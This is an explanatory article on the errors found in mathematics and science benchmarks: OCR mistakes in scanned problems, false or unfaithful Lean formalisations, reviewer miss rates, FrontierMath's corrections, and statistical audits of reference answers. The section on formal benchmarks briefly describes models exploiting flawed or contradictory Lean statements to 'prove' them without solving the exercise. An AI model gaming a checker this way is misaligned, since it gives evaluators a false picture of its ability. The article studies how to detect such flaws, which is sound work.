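Hao and colleagues built PutnamGAP, their collection of Putnam competition problems, mostly from scanned books. They cropped the pages by hand so that each problem, with any diagram, became one image, and joined the pieces when a problem ran over a page break. MathNet's builders matched problems and solutions automatically. Cropping by hand avoids that step, but it would be very slow for a collection of 30,000 problems.

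They sent each image to Mathpix, the OCR program that SciBench's builders also used, and got back LaTeX that compiled without errors. They kept only the text of the problem, without page layout or custom commands. Then they typeset the LaTeX as a new PDF and compared it by eye with the scan.

A set of automatic corrections dealt with the mistakes that Mathpix often makes:

- confusing the letter l with the digit 1
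- confusing the digit 0 with the letter O
- confusing commas with full stops in decimals from European sources
- starting or ending a subscript in the wrong place
- adding unnecessary commands for upright type

Some conversion errors can change a problem without causing a LaTeX error. If a subscript ends too early, x₁₂ (the twelfth variable) becomes x₁2, which looks like the first variable followed by a 2. Automatic corrections can also introduce errors. For example, a rule that turned every isolated l into a 1 would ruin a problem about a rod of length l. Volunteers therefore spot-checked every problem before it entered the collection.

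### When 2¹⁰ becomes 210

An OCR error can change a problem's correct answer while the reference answer stays the same. Suppose a textbook asks how many positive divisors 2¹⁰ has. The divisors are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2¹⁰, so the reference answer is 11. In LaTeX, the number is `2^{10}`. If the OCR program misses that the 10 is an exponent, it outputs `210`, which is also valid LaTeX. But 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 has 2⁴ = 16 divisors, because each divisor either includes or omits each of the four primes. A model that answers 16 is marked wrong, even though it solved the problem it was given.

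*DOCR-Inspector* (2025), a study of errors in converted documents, includes lost superscript markers among the mistakes that change or break a formula's meaning. Some common checks would miss this one:

| Check | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Compile the LaTeX | No, because 210 is valid |
| Correct commonly confused characters | No, because all three digits are right |
| Compare the stored text with the OCR output | No, because both contain 210 |
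| Compare the typeset problem with the scan | Yes, if the reader notices the size and height of the 10 |
| Run a second OCR program | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake |
| Solve the stored problem | Yes, because 16 does not match 11 |

The last check shows only that something is wrong. Someone still has to look at the page to find out whether the error is in the problem or the reference answer.

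Comparing the typeset problem with the scan is the most direct check, but a model normally reads the LaTeX source instead. In LaTeX, a caret raises only the next character unless braces group several together, so `2^10` prints as 2¹0. A person checking the page would reject that, but a model would probably take the source to mean 2¹⁰. The checker should still correct it, although it matters less than a plain 210, which no longer shows that 10 is an exponent.

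Comparing the LaTeX code of two formulas is a poor substitute for comparing how they look when printed. One common measure, edit distance, counts the characters to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing `2^{10}` to `210` takes three deletions, while changing it to `{2}^{{10}}`, which prints the same number as the original, takes four additions. The wrong version is therefore closer to the original by this measure.

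*olmOCR 2* (2025) describes a better test, which typesets the OCR output and a correct LaTeX version, then compares the relative positions of the symbols. Because the test needs a correct version, it is useful for evaluating OCR programs but can't check a newly scanned book.

### How often OCR gets formulas wrong

Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, compared nine OCR systems, including their own, on olmOCR-bench, which uses this kind of test. Two of its categories cover mathematics, one with pages from papers on the preprint server arXiv and the other with old scanned pages. These are the shares of tests that six of the systems failed:

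| System | arXiv papers | Old scans |
|---|---|---|
| OCRia-1 | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| LightOnOCR-3-4B | 13.1% | 21.2% |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 17.4% | 27.7% |

OCRia-1 failed 440 of the arXiv tests, but 143 of those failures were not real errors, because its formula looked the same as the reference and only the LaTeX took an unexpected form. Counting those as correct lowers its failure rate from 15.0% to 10.1%. Higher image quality also raised OCRia-1's score on the whole benchmark, by 2.4 points when Rangapur and colleagues gave it about twice as much image data per page.

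Even a 10% error rate per formula would be far too high for a benchmark without further checking. If a problem contains three formulas, each with an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Errors probably cluster on badly printed pages, which would make the true figure lower, but many problems would still need correction.

OmniDocBench, a set of document pages sorted by type, provides the most direct evidence for textbooks and exams. *GutenOCR* (2026) tested models on formulas cropped from its English pages, using Character Detection Matching (CDM), which typesets the model's formula and the reference formula and measures how well their symbols match. A perfect score is 1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.991 on textbook formulas and 0.955 on exam formulas.

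CDM scores look better than the pass rates partly because CDM gives partial credit. In a formula with 25 symbols, one wrong symbol lowers the score by only about 0.04, even if it changes the answer. An average of 0.955 could therefore mean that nearly every formula contains a small error, or that most are perfect and a few are very bad. The models also received already cropped formulas, so the scores don't include mistakes in finding formulas on the page.

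Errors also occur in ordinary words. The same Qwen model had a character error rate of 2.9% on textbook text and 1.6% on exam text. At those rates, a 500-character problem would contain on average about 15 wrong characters if it came from a textbook and 8 if it came from an exam, though many would be harmless.

Specialised OCR training doesn't always help with mathematics. *GutenOCR* reports on Qwen models that were trained further, mainly on business documents and scientific articles. The smaller model became much better at locating text, but its overall formula score fell from 0.936 to 0.866.

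Accuracy also depends on the language of the page. In *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026), the best model scored 0.977 on formulas from English pages and 0.904 on those from Chinese pages. Builders who use Chinese competitions can therefore expect to make more corrections.

Newer systems do better on OmniDocBench. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula score of 98.50 out of 100 on version 1.6. But scores depend heavily on the test pages. The same report lists a score of 91.40 for another system, Logics-Parsing-v2, on the harder Wild-OmniDocBench. That system scored 65.6 on formulas on a different benchmark, introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026).

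There is less evidence about Mathpix, even though several benchmark teams have relied on it. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) places it among the systems that scored above 9.6 out of 10, though even the best systems occasionally made severe errors. All the test pages were synthetic PDFs, so the score is weak evidence of Mathpix's accuracy on a scan of a decades-old Putnam book.

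Neither olmOCR-bench nor OmniDocBench has a separate category for competition booklets. The closest categories are probably exam papers for recent booklets and old scans for older ones.

Some OCR errors are hard to notice because the result is still plausible mathematics. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* includes an insurance formula in which a small t, written at the lower left of a V, marks the time. One OCR system read this as division by t. A reader who didn't know the notation would have no reason to suspect an error without seeing the page.

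### Adding what an exercise takes from the rest of the book

Textbook exercises often depend on a lemma or theorem printed elsewhere in the book. For *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 253 exercises in *Randomized Algorithms*, a graduate textbook by Rajeev Motwani and Prabhakar Raghavan. They took screenshots of the exercises, joined the parts of any exercise that continued on another page, and added by hand the lemmas and theorems that the exercises cited.

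Explicit references such as "Using Lemma 3.2" are easy to spot. But an exercise may also use, without a reference, a symbol or convention introduced much earlier in the chapter. A benchmark builder has to know the chapter to notice that this information is missing.

Cao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to transcribe the images into LaTeX. If an image was hard to read, they retyped and typeset the exercise and gave the model the clean version. A researcher then checked every transcription for invented variables, errors in formulas and changes of meaning.

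A different kind of problem came from the model's instructions, which were to convert "the theorem or lemma shown in the image" into a formal theorem or lemma. Many exercises are questions instead. One is to use random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, to choose a number from 0 to n − 1 so that every number is equally likely. Part of the task is to find how many bits this takes in the worst case.

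A string of k random bits has 2ᵏ equally likely values, which divide evenly among n numbers only if n divides 2ᵏ. If n is a power of 2, log₂ n bits are enough. For any other n, no fixed number of bits is always enough, so the number needed in the worst case has no limit.

The stored version has none of this. It states as a theorem that the worst-case number "is determined" both when n is a power of 2 and when it is not. A model could reasonably claim to have proved that without finding the number, and it is unclear what a complete proof should contain. The human reviewers did not correct it.

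The stored version of another exercise gives too much help. The task is to get fair coin flips from a biased coin, but the text includes the procedure, so the model only has to show that it works, not find it. The procedure is to flip the coin twice, output heads for heads–tails and tails for tails–heads, and start again if the two flips match. If the coin lands heads with probability p, both mixed results have probability p(1 − p), so the output is fair.

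Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models tested and scored highest, at 66.4%. It may have benefited slightly from working with statements it had written. It also checked the proofs, which is a more obvious source of bias.

### Correction by hand, figures and translation

Benchmark builders can use OCR software that reads formulas poorly if people type the formulas by hand. For *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 physics problems from olympiad contestants' training materials. They scanned the pages at 300 dots per inch and ran Tesseract, a general-purpose OCR program that can handle text and simple symbols. Physics researchers corrected all the output, and the team converted the mathematics in the answers and solutions to LaTeX by hand.

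Transcribing the problems took a great deal of typing. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 11,586 problems, and 76% of the answers were symbolic expressions or equations. Expert correction helps because a physicist may notice that the two sides of an equation have different units. But an expert may also type the correct formula without noticing a misprint in the original, so the reference answer no longer matches the book's. This usually improves the problem, but builders should record the change.

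*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used Mathpix to convert olympiad problems in four sciences, and team members checked every converted item. This probably left them with fewer formulas to retype than PhysElite's builders had. Neither paper compares the final error rates, so it is unclear which method produced cleaner text.

Figures need as much care as formulas. Some Omni-MATH problems lost their figures, but a builder can also include too many. In PhysElite's source material, the page image contained both the problem and the solution, so the team had to separate the diagram that sets up the problem from diagrams that illustrate the solution. When Xu and colleagues also gave six models a solution diagram, all six answered more problems correctly, with gains of 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. A builder who attached a solution diagram by mistake would therefore make the problem slightly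 easier.

The arrangement of figures also affects scores. OMIBench problems have about three images on average. When Chen and colleagues combined each problem's images into one large picture, without changing the question or the information, models consistently scored higher. Two benchmarks with the same problems could therefore produce different scores if one stores the figures separately and the other combines them.

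OMIBench used Google Translate for problems in other languages, then had human experts verify the results. A fluent translation can still change the mathematics. In French, *positif* normally includes zero, while "positive" in English does not. A French problem about the *entiers positifs* less than 10 concerns ten numbers, from 0 to 9, but a literal English translation covers only nine. A reviewer who knew both languages but not this convention would probably approve the translation.

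PhysElite has every problem in both Chinese and English, and nearly all the models scored higher in English. Differences in translation and the greater amount of English in the models' training data could both contribute to this.

### Translating problems into a formal language

Some benchmarks also translate problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so proofs can be marked without a human reader. PutnamBench, for example, has 640 Putnam problems in Lean. The computer checks a proof only against the Lean statement, so it can't detect a mistranslation of the printed problem.

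*Ground False*, an audit of formal mathematics benchmarks, examined 367 problems from ProofNet, which contains exercises from undergraduate textbooks. It found that 104 of the Lean statements (28%) were false. Another 100 (27%) were not false but did not match the original exercise.

For example, suppose an exercise asks for a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", the Lean statement is false, because 2 is prime and even, so no model can prove it. If the translator instead writes that *some* prime greater than 2 is odd, the statement is true but unfaithful. A model can prove it by giving 3 as an example, without showing anything about the other primes.

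If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover can prove at most 263, or 71.7%. An unfaithful statement can be easier than the exercise, as in the example, or harder. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, which also examined Lean datasets, found that defects could both raise and lower the scores of theorem-proving models.

The count of false statements is more reliable than the count of unfaithful ones because a counterexample can prove a statement false, whereas *Ground False* acknowledges that faithfulness is partly a matter of judgement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes an earlier correction of ProofNet that found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries. The team read every statement, used software to search for counterexamples, and inspected model-written proofs to see whether they exploited a flaw. They also looked for assumptions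 that contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction and a model can then "prove" the statement without doing the exercise.

Some translation errors come from Lean's own conventions. In ordinary arithmetic, (n − 1) + 1 always equals n. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n = 0, (n − 1) + 1 therefore equals 1 instead of 0. A translator has to add the condition that n is at least 1, or use integers.

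Competition problems have similar faults. miniF2F is an older benchmark of olympiad-style problems written in both ordinary language and Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found discrepancies between the two versions of more than half the problems. It also tested models on translating a problem into Lean and then proving it. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% for the combined task if the two steps were independent. The best accuracy in the new test was about 36%, and the researchers attributed a considerable part of the drop to the mismatched statements.

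*Ground False* applied its method to six other benchmarks and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. It attributes most of this variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark.

Careful human translation still leaves errors that newer models can find. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 research papers. People wrote and reviewed all the Lean statements, then ran three searches for errors with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The searches found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers, and the team corrected them before release. In another seven papers, the published theorem itself was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

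## Checking problems and reference answers by hand

A problem copied exactly from a book can still be faulty, because the book may contain a misprint or its author may have made a mistake. Most benchmark papers report some human checking, often called "human verification". The term covers tasks that take from a few seconds to several days per problem and catch very different errors.

### What each check can catch

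The quickest check is to confirm that the text compiles, as SciBench's annotators did. The PutnamGAP team compared typeset problems with the scans, which takes a little longer and catches most conversion errors. Ballon and colleagues read Omni-MATH problems to judge whether each was complete, with a question, its figure and all the information a solver needs.

Solving a problem takes much more time than reading it. In a blind solve, the reviewer works out an answer without seeing the reference answer and then compares the two. In a specialist review, an expert in the subject usually reads the problem and its solution together, looking for false steps and missing assumptions.

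These are the faults that each check would normally catch:

| Fault | Compile | Compare with page | Read for completeness | Solve blind | Specialist review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket breaks the LaTeX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2¹⁰ stored as 210 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Figure missing | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Exercise needs a value from an earlier page | No | No | Usually | Yes | Usually |
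| Book's answer is wrong | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Wording has two reasonable meanings | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Solution relies on a false theorem | No | No | No | If the solver knows the field | Usually |
| Marking program rejects a right answer | No | No | No | If the program marks the solver's answer | No |

A blind solve works best when the reference answer is hard to match by accident. Suppose the reference answer is wrong and the solver makes a mistake on 20% of problems. If the answer is yes or no, every mistake matches the reference, so the solver confirms the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the answer is a twelve-digit number, a mistake will almost never match the reference unless the solver and the author made the same mistake.

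When a human solver's answer differs from the reference answer, someone still has to find out which is right. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions an unsolved problem whose author thinks models fail because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. A human solver could make the same assumption and report a correct reference answer as wrong.

Specialist review also varies in depth. The experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. In that time, a specialist can spot a misused term but would probably miss a wrong answer at the end of a long calculation.

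### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose a benchmark has 50 faulty problems and each reviewer misses 40% of the faults. The first reviewer leaves 20 undetected. A second, working independently, misses 40% of those, which leaves 8, or 16% of the original faults. A third would leave about 3.

Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates is valid only if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss the faults that the first one missed than any others. This is rarely true when both read the same written solution. They follow the same steps in the same order, and if the solution leaves out a case, nothing prompts either of them to look for it.

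For example, suppose a quarter of the faults are invisible to anyone who follows the written solution, and each reviewer misses 20% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. But together they miss

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.28,

so 14 faulty problems remain instead of 8. Adding more readers of the same kind can never bring the number below 12.5, a quarter of 50.

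More generally, let m be the average chance that a reviewer misses a fault, and let v be the variance of that chance across faults. If two reviewers are otherwise independent, the share of faults they both miss is m² + v. The 16% figure assumes that v is zero, meaning that every fault is equally easy to spot. In the example, v is 0.12.

When reviewers tend to miss the same faults, a check also looks more thorough than it was. A builder can estimate how many faults remain from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one reviewer finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* faults are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Two independent reviewers would each find 30 of the 50 faults, with 18 in common, so the estimate would be 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which is correct.

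With the shared blind spot, each reviewer still finds 30 faults, but 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is now 30 × 30 / 24 = 37.5. The two lists contain 36 different faults, so the builder would conclude that only one or two remain, when there are actually 14. High agreement between reviewers can therefore mean that they found nearly every fault, or that they missed the same ones.

One remedy is to have the second person solve the problem from scratch without seeing the written solution, so a gap in it can't mislead them. Solvers miss faults too, but for other reasons, which brings the combined miss rate closer to 16%. Builders can also estimate a reviewer's miss rate by planting known errors. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, the miss rate is about 40%, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

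### What reading missed in Omni-MATH

A mathematician read every Omni-MATH problem twice. Ballon and colleagues then had GPT-5 answer the 4,181 problems that suited final-answer marking and compared the marks from two judges, which disagreed on 338 answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements to decide which judge was right, and in 14 cases they found a fault in the dataset. Eleven problems had a wrong or incomplete reference answer, and the other three were ill-posed, with ambiguities that became clear only when someone tried to solve them.

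One of the eleven problems is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and all four work. For (3, 1), for example, mn − 1 is 2 and m² + n² is 10, which is 5 times as large.

A solver has to look for other pairs and can quickly find one by setting n = 2. Then 2m − 1 must divide m² + 4, so it must also divide 4(m² + 4). Since 4(m² + 4) = (2m − 1)(2m + 1) + 17, 2m − 1 must divide 17, which means m is 1 or 9. The list includes the solution with m = 1 but omits (9, 2), which works because 9² + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17.

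There are infinitely many pairs. GPT-5 answered with all positive integers satisfying m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), and the mathematicians confirmed, with help from a panel of models, that this covers every pair. For a fixed n, the equation is quadratic in m and its two solutions add up to 5n, so any pair (m, n) leads to another, (5n − m, n). For example, (2, 9) gives (43, 9). Substituting the listed pairs confirms that they belong in the answer but can't show whether any are missing.

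Faulty problems are especially likely to make judges disagree, so the 14% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Applying it to all 338 disagreements gives an estimate of about 47 faulty problems, or 1.1% of the 4,181. The true number is probably higher, because two judges can also agree with each other when the reference answer is wrong.

The original reading did not set out to check the reference answers, so only three of the 14 faults, the ill-posed statements, are clear misses. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation for those three, because Marthe Ballon, who revised the dataset, was also one of the two mathematicians who later examined the disagreements. Examining them required working through the mathematics.

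### Expert review of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented test of specialist review because its builder, Epoch AI, published error estimates from several stages. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and it commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch ran the reviews itself, and outsiders can't check the results because most of the problems are private. However, Epoch had little to gain from reporting that so many of its own problems were faulty, which makes its later figures more credible.

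In the original procedure described in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with answers that a program could check, such as large integers. Other expert mathematicians then reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty rating. They also checked that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

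Epoch then had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 had errors that needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet, and promised more expert review and a larger bounty programme for reporting errors.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimates a slightly higher error rate for the original release, 7%, and doesn't explain the difference. Epoch was correcting errors as it found them, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

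The FrontierMath announcement does not mention blind solving. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, so blind solving would have been slow. At eight hours each, 300 problems would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. By comparison, solving all 869 SciBench problems at 15 minutes each would take about 217 hours. For many FrontierMath problems, it would also be hard to find a second person who knew the field well enough.

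### Errors that came to light later

The first sample problem that Epoch published, on Artin's primitive root conjecture in number theory, contained a formula that made no sense. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the error took five minutes to spot, but apparently nobody had told Epoch about it in the four months since publication. The problem's author confirmed the error in the comments, and Epoch fixed it.

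The author thought calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong, because models had reportedly tried approaches that gave nearly correct answers. The models seem to have inferred the intended formula. An expert reviewer can do the same without noticing, and then approve a statement that is wrong as written.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the statement of another public problem contained a mistake, and that several models had correctly answered the problem as stated, with 281,718,171,540. Epoch corrected the statement in January 2026. When several solvers give the same twelve-digit number and it differs from the reference answer, that is strong evidence of a fault.

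That month, Epoch also found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. One problem's grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Reading the problem and its solution would not have exposed that error. The other problem had an error in its statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved it once Epoch had corrected the statement.

### The June 2026 correction

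In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review assisted by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and began a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems that Epoch corrected or removed:

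| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% |

Epoch could repair most of the faulty problems, but it removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, although Epoch does not explain the removals.

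### How far 7% and 42% are comparable

The 7% and 42% figures may be based on slightly different definitions of an error. The 7% covered fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the reference answer or the program that checks it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors behind the 42% as "small but critical". A small error can easily be critical in a final-answer problem, because a missing condition or a wrong sign may change the answer completely. But Epoch does not publish a breakdown, so some corrections may have fixed mistakes that would not have misled a solver.

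Model results from before the correction suggest that this was often the case. By October 2025, Epoch AI had seen models solve 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, leaving 125 unsolved. The following June, Epoch corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers, of which at least 118 must have been private. If every error had made the stored answer unreachable, at least 118 of the 125 unsolved problems would have been faulty, and models would already have solved all but seven at most of the sound ones. Models had more likely solved some of the faulty problems, as can happen when a solver guesses the intended meaning.

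Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Seven per cent of 350 problems is about 25, so if the early estimate was right, only about one in six of the 147 errors could have been fatal. That is hard to reconcile with the May notice, because if just over half of those flags were valid, at least 17% of the problems had fatal errors. All the models' scores also rose after the correction, so at least some of the errors had been lowering them.

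Sampling error in the second review is not a good explanation either. An error rate of exactly 1 in 20 requires a sample of at least 20 problems. If 42% of problems had errors that the reviewers could recognise, the chance of finding at most one in a random sample of 20 would be about 0.03%.

The two figures cover different sets of problems. The early estimate came from the version released in 2024, while the 42% includes problems that Epoch added later, among them Tier 4. Adding Tier 4 did not cause the increase, because its error rate was slightly lower than that of the other tiers.

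The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. They found errors in about 5% of problems. If the real rate in their sample was 17%, they caught about 30% of the faulty problems, and if it was 42%, they caught only 12%. Both figures are well below the 60% assumed in the example with two reviewers. An error rate from a second review includes only the errors that the reviewers noticed, so it should be treated as a minimum.

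The low estimate also affected how Epoch interpreted its results. In October 2025, it calculated that repeated attempts by all available models would solve at most 70% of the problems. It allowed 10% for errors, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the other 20% were probably beyond those models. With errors in 42% of the problems, the models may have failed to solve some of that 20% because the problems were faulty.

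Even the 42% probably leaves out problems that had correct answers but could be solved in unintended ways. The mathematician Jay Pantone found that models had solved two of his Tier 4 problems with valid numerical shortcuts he didn't intend. The original reviewers had checked for shortcuts, but people who already know the intended method may find it hard to imagine another.

Epoch AI's page for the corrected Tier 4 listed no further corrections as of 17 November 2026. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 when the corrected version came out in June. That is about 36 of the 41 private problems, so probably no more than five still had wrong reference answers.

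## Finding wrong reference answers with models and statistics

Reading every problem closely takes too long for most benchmarks, so researchers also use models to pick out the problems that people should read. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath, for example, began with an AI-assisted review.

### Models that agree against the reference answer

In the basic method, several models solve each problem, and people inspect the cases where the models agree with each other but not with the reference answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a wrong reference answer in MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The question asks which of four options is a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect a population's growth. The reference answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, which is not alive.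 The right option is a sudden reduction in the population's food. If a dozen models all chose the food, a person would then check the reference answer.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this on a larger scale in a preprint of 1 December 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the reference answer.

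The reference answer was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other. One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The reference answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because consumption rises by as much as net exports fall.

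At least 91% of the disputes therefore came from wrong reference answers, but searching for unanimous disputes also missed many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 reference answers among the questions Yue and Vance compared, and the twelve models unanimously disputed only 34 of the original answers.

Requiring all twelve models to agree is a strict rule, because one model's mistake is enough to hide a wrong reference answer. If each model independently gave the right answer to 93% of the questions with wrong reference answers, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them.

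The overlap formula for two reviewers also works here. The models' disputes exposed 63 errors and MMLU-Redux corrected 85, with 34 on both lists, so the estimated total is 63 × 85 / 34, or about 158. The lists contain 114 different errors, so about 44 would remain undiscovered, or more if the models and the experts tended to catch the same obvious ones.

### Inspecting the disputes

A looser rule finds more suspicious problems but produces more false alarms. For example, requiring at least eight of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models to agree against the reference answer flagged 94 medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited these questions without seeing the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the reference answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the reference answer, examined every objection.

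Objections held up for 59 of the 94 questions (63%), but the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer for only 45 of the 94 (48%). Agreement among models was better evidence that a question was faulty than that the models' answer was right. Replacing the reference answers with the models' most common answers would have introduced new errors.

Human reviewers also disagree about why an answer was marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physics PhD students reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong and decided whether the fault lay with the problem, the marking program or the model. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and agreed on 140 (71%). In 53 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the problem or its reference solution and the other did not. A third reviewer settled these cases. The students had read a preliminary AI-written review, which could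 have led both to the same mistake, so some of the agreements may also be wrong.

### How HLE-Verified rechecked Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined models with expert reviewers to recheck all 2,500 problems in Humanity's Last Exam. Their first stage sorted out the problems that were usable as they stood:

1. Outside experts judged the problem, the reference answer and the written solution separately.
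2. Several leading models attempted each problem eight times. A program compared their answers with the reference answer, allowing for differences in rounding and format, and highlighted strong disagreement between the models and the experts.
3. Internal reviewers weighed this evidence and kept a problem only if both the problem and its reference answer seemed sound.

In the second stage, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to problems that seemed repairable, without changing what each problem was meant to test. Models could suggest further repairs, but internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them to produce the final version. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could reliably settle what was correct.

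| Result | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the written solution, not the reference answer, and so have no effect on a model's mark. The "uncertain" label covers problems that need unusual assumptions, outside sources or expertise the team lacked, so these problems are not necessarily faulty. Among the mathematics problems that failed the first stage, the reviewers judged 36.8% of the reference answers wrong and left fewer than 4% undecided. In engineering and the humanities, they left most undecided.

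One of the corrected problems concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and a larger "target" model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where each P is the probability that model assigns to the piece. The problem asks for the acceptance rate when the same model is both draft and target. The original answer was less than 1, because chips can round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. Both answers have some basis, so they also had to treat the problem as a question about the algorithm rather than the hardware.

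All of the researchers work for Alibaba, including its Qwen team, which builds models that compete on this benchmark. They had an interest in the result and made the final decisions themselves. The risk of bias is greater for judgement calls such as the one about speculative decoding, because a revision that adopts the answer models usually give will raise scores. But they released the revisions with notes so that outsiders could check them, and Qwen's score rose by about as much as its rivals' scores.

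### Problems that strong models fail more often than weak ones

An auditor can also look for suspicious patterns in the marks, without comparing the answers themselves. Suppose ten models with overall scores from 30% to 90% attempt two problems, and exactly two models are marked correct on each:

| Overall score | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
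| Problem A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Problems A and B have the same 20% success rate, but the correlation between models' marks on the problem and their overall scores is 0.65 for A and −0.47 for B. Problem A looks hard but sound, because only the two best models solved it. Problem B is suspect, because a wrong reference answer could explain the negative correlation. Strong models would find the right answer and be marked wrong, while a few weak models would guess the reference answer.

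*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports both patterns in MMLU. Models' results on one question had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on the rest of the test. For two other questions, the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these two.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* when a negative correlation is suspicious. If a model's overall score captures everything the test measures about it, a better model has a better chance on every problem, and all the correlations should be positive. A benchmark that tests several skills can have negative correlations even when its problems are sound. For example, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 overall on ComBench but could beat it on constructions, so this check might wrongly flag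 construction problems in a benchmark that has only a few of them.

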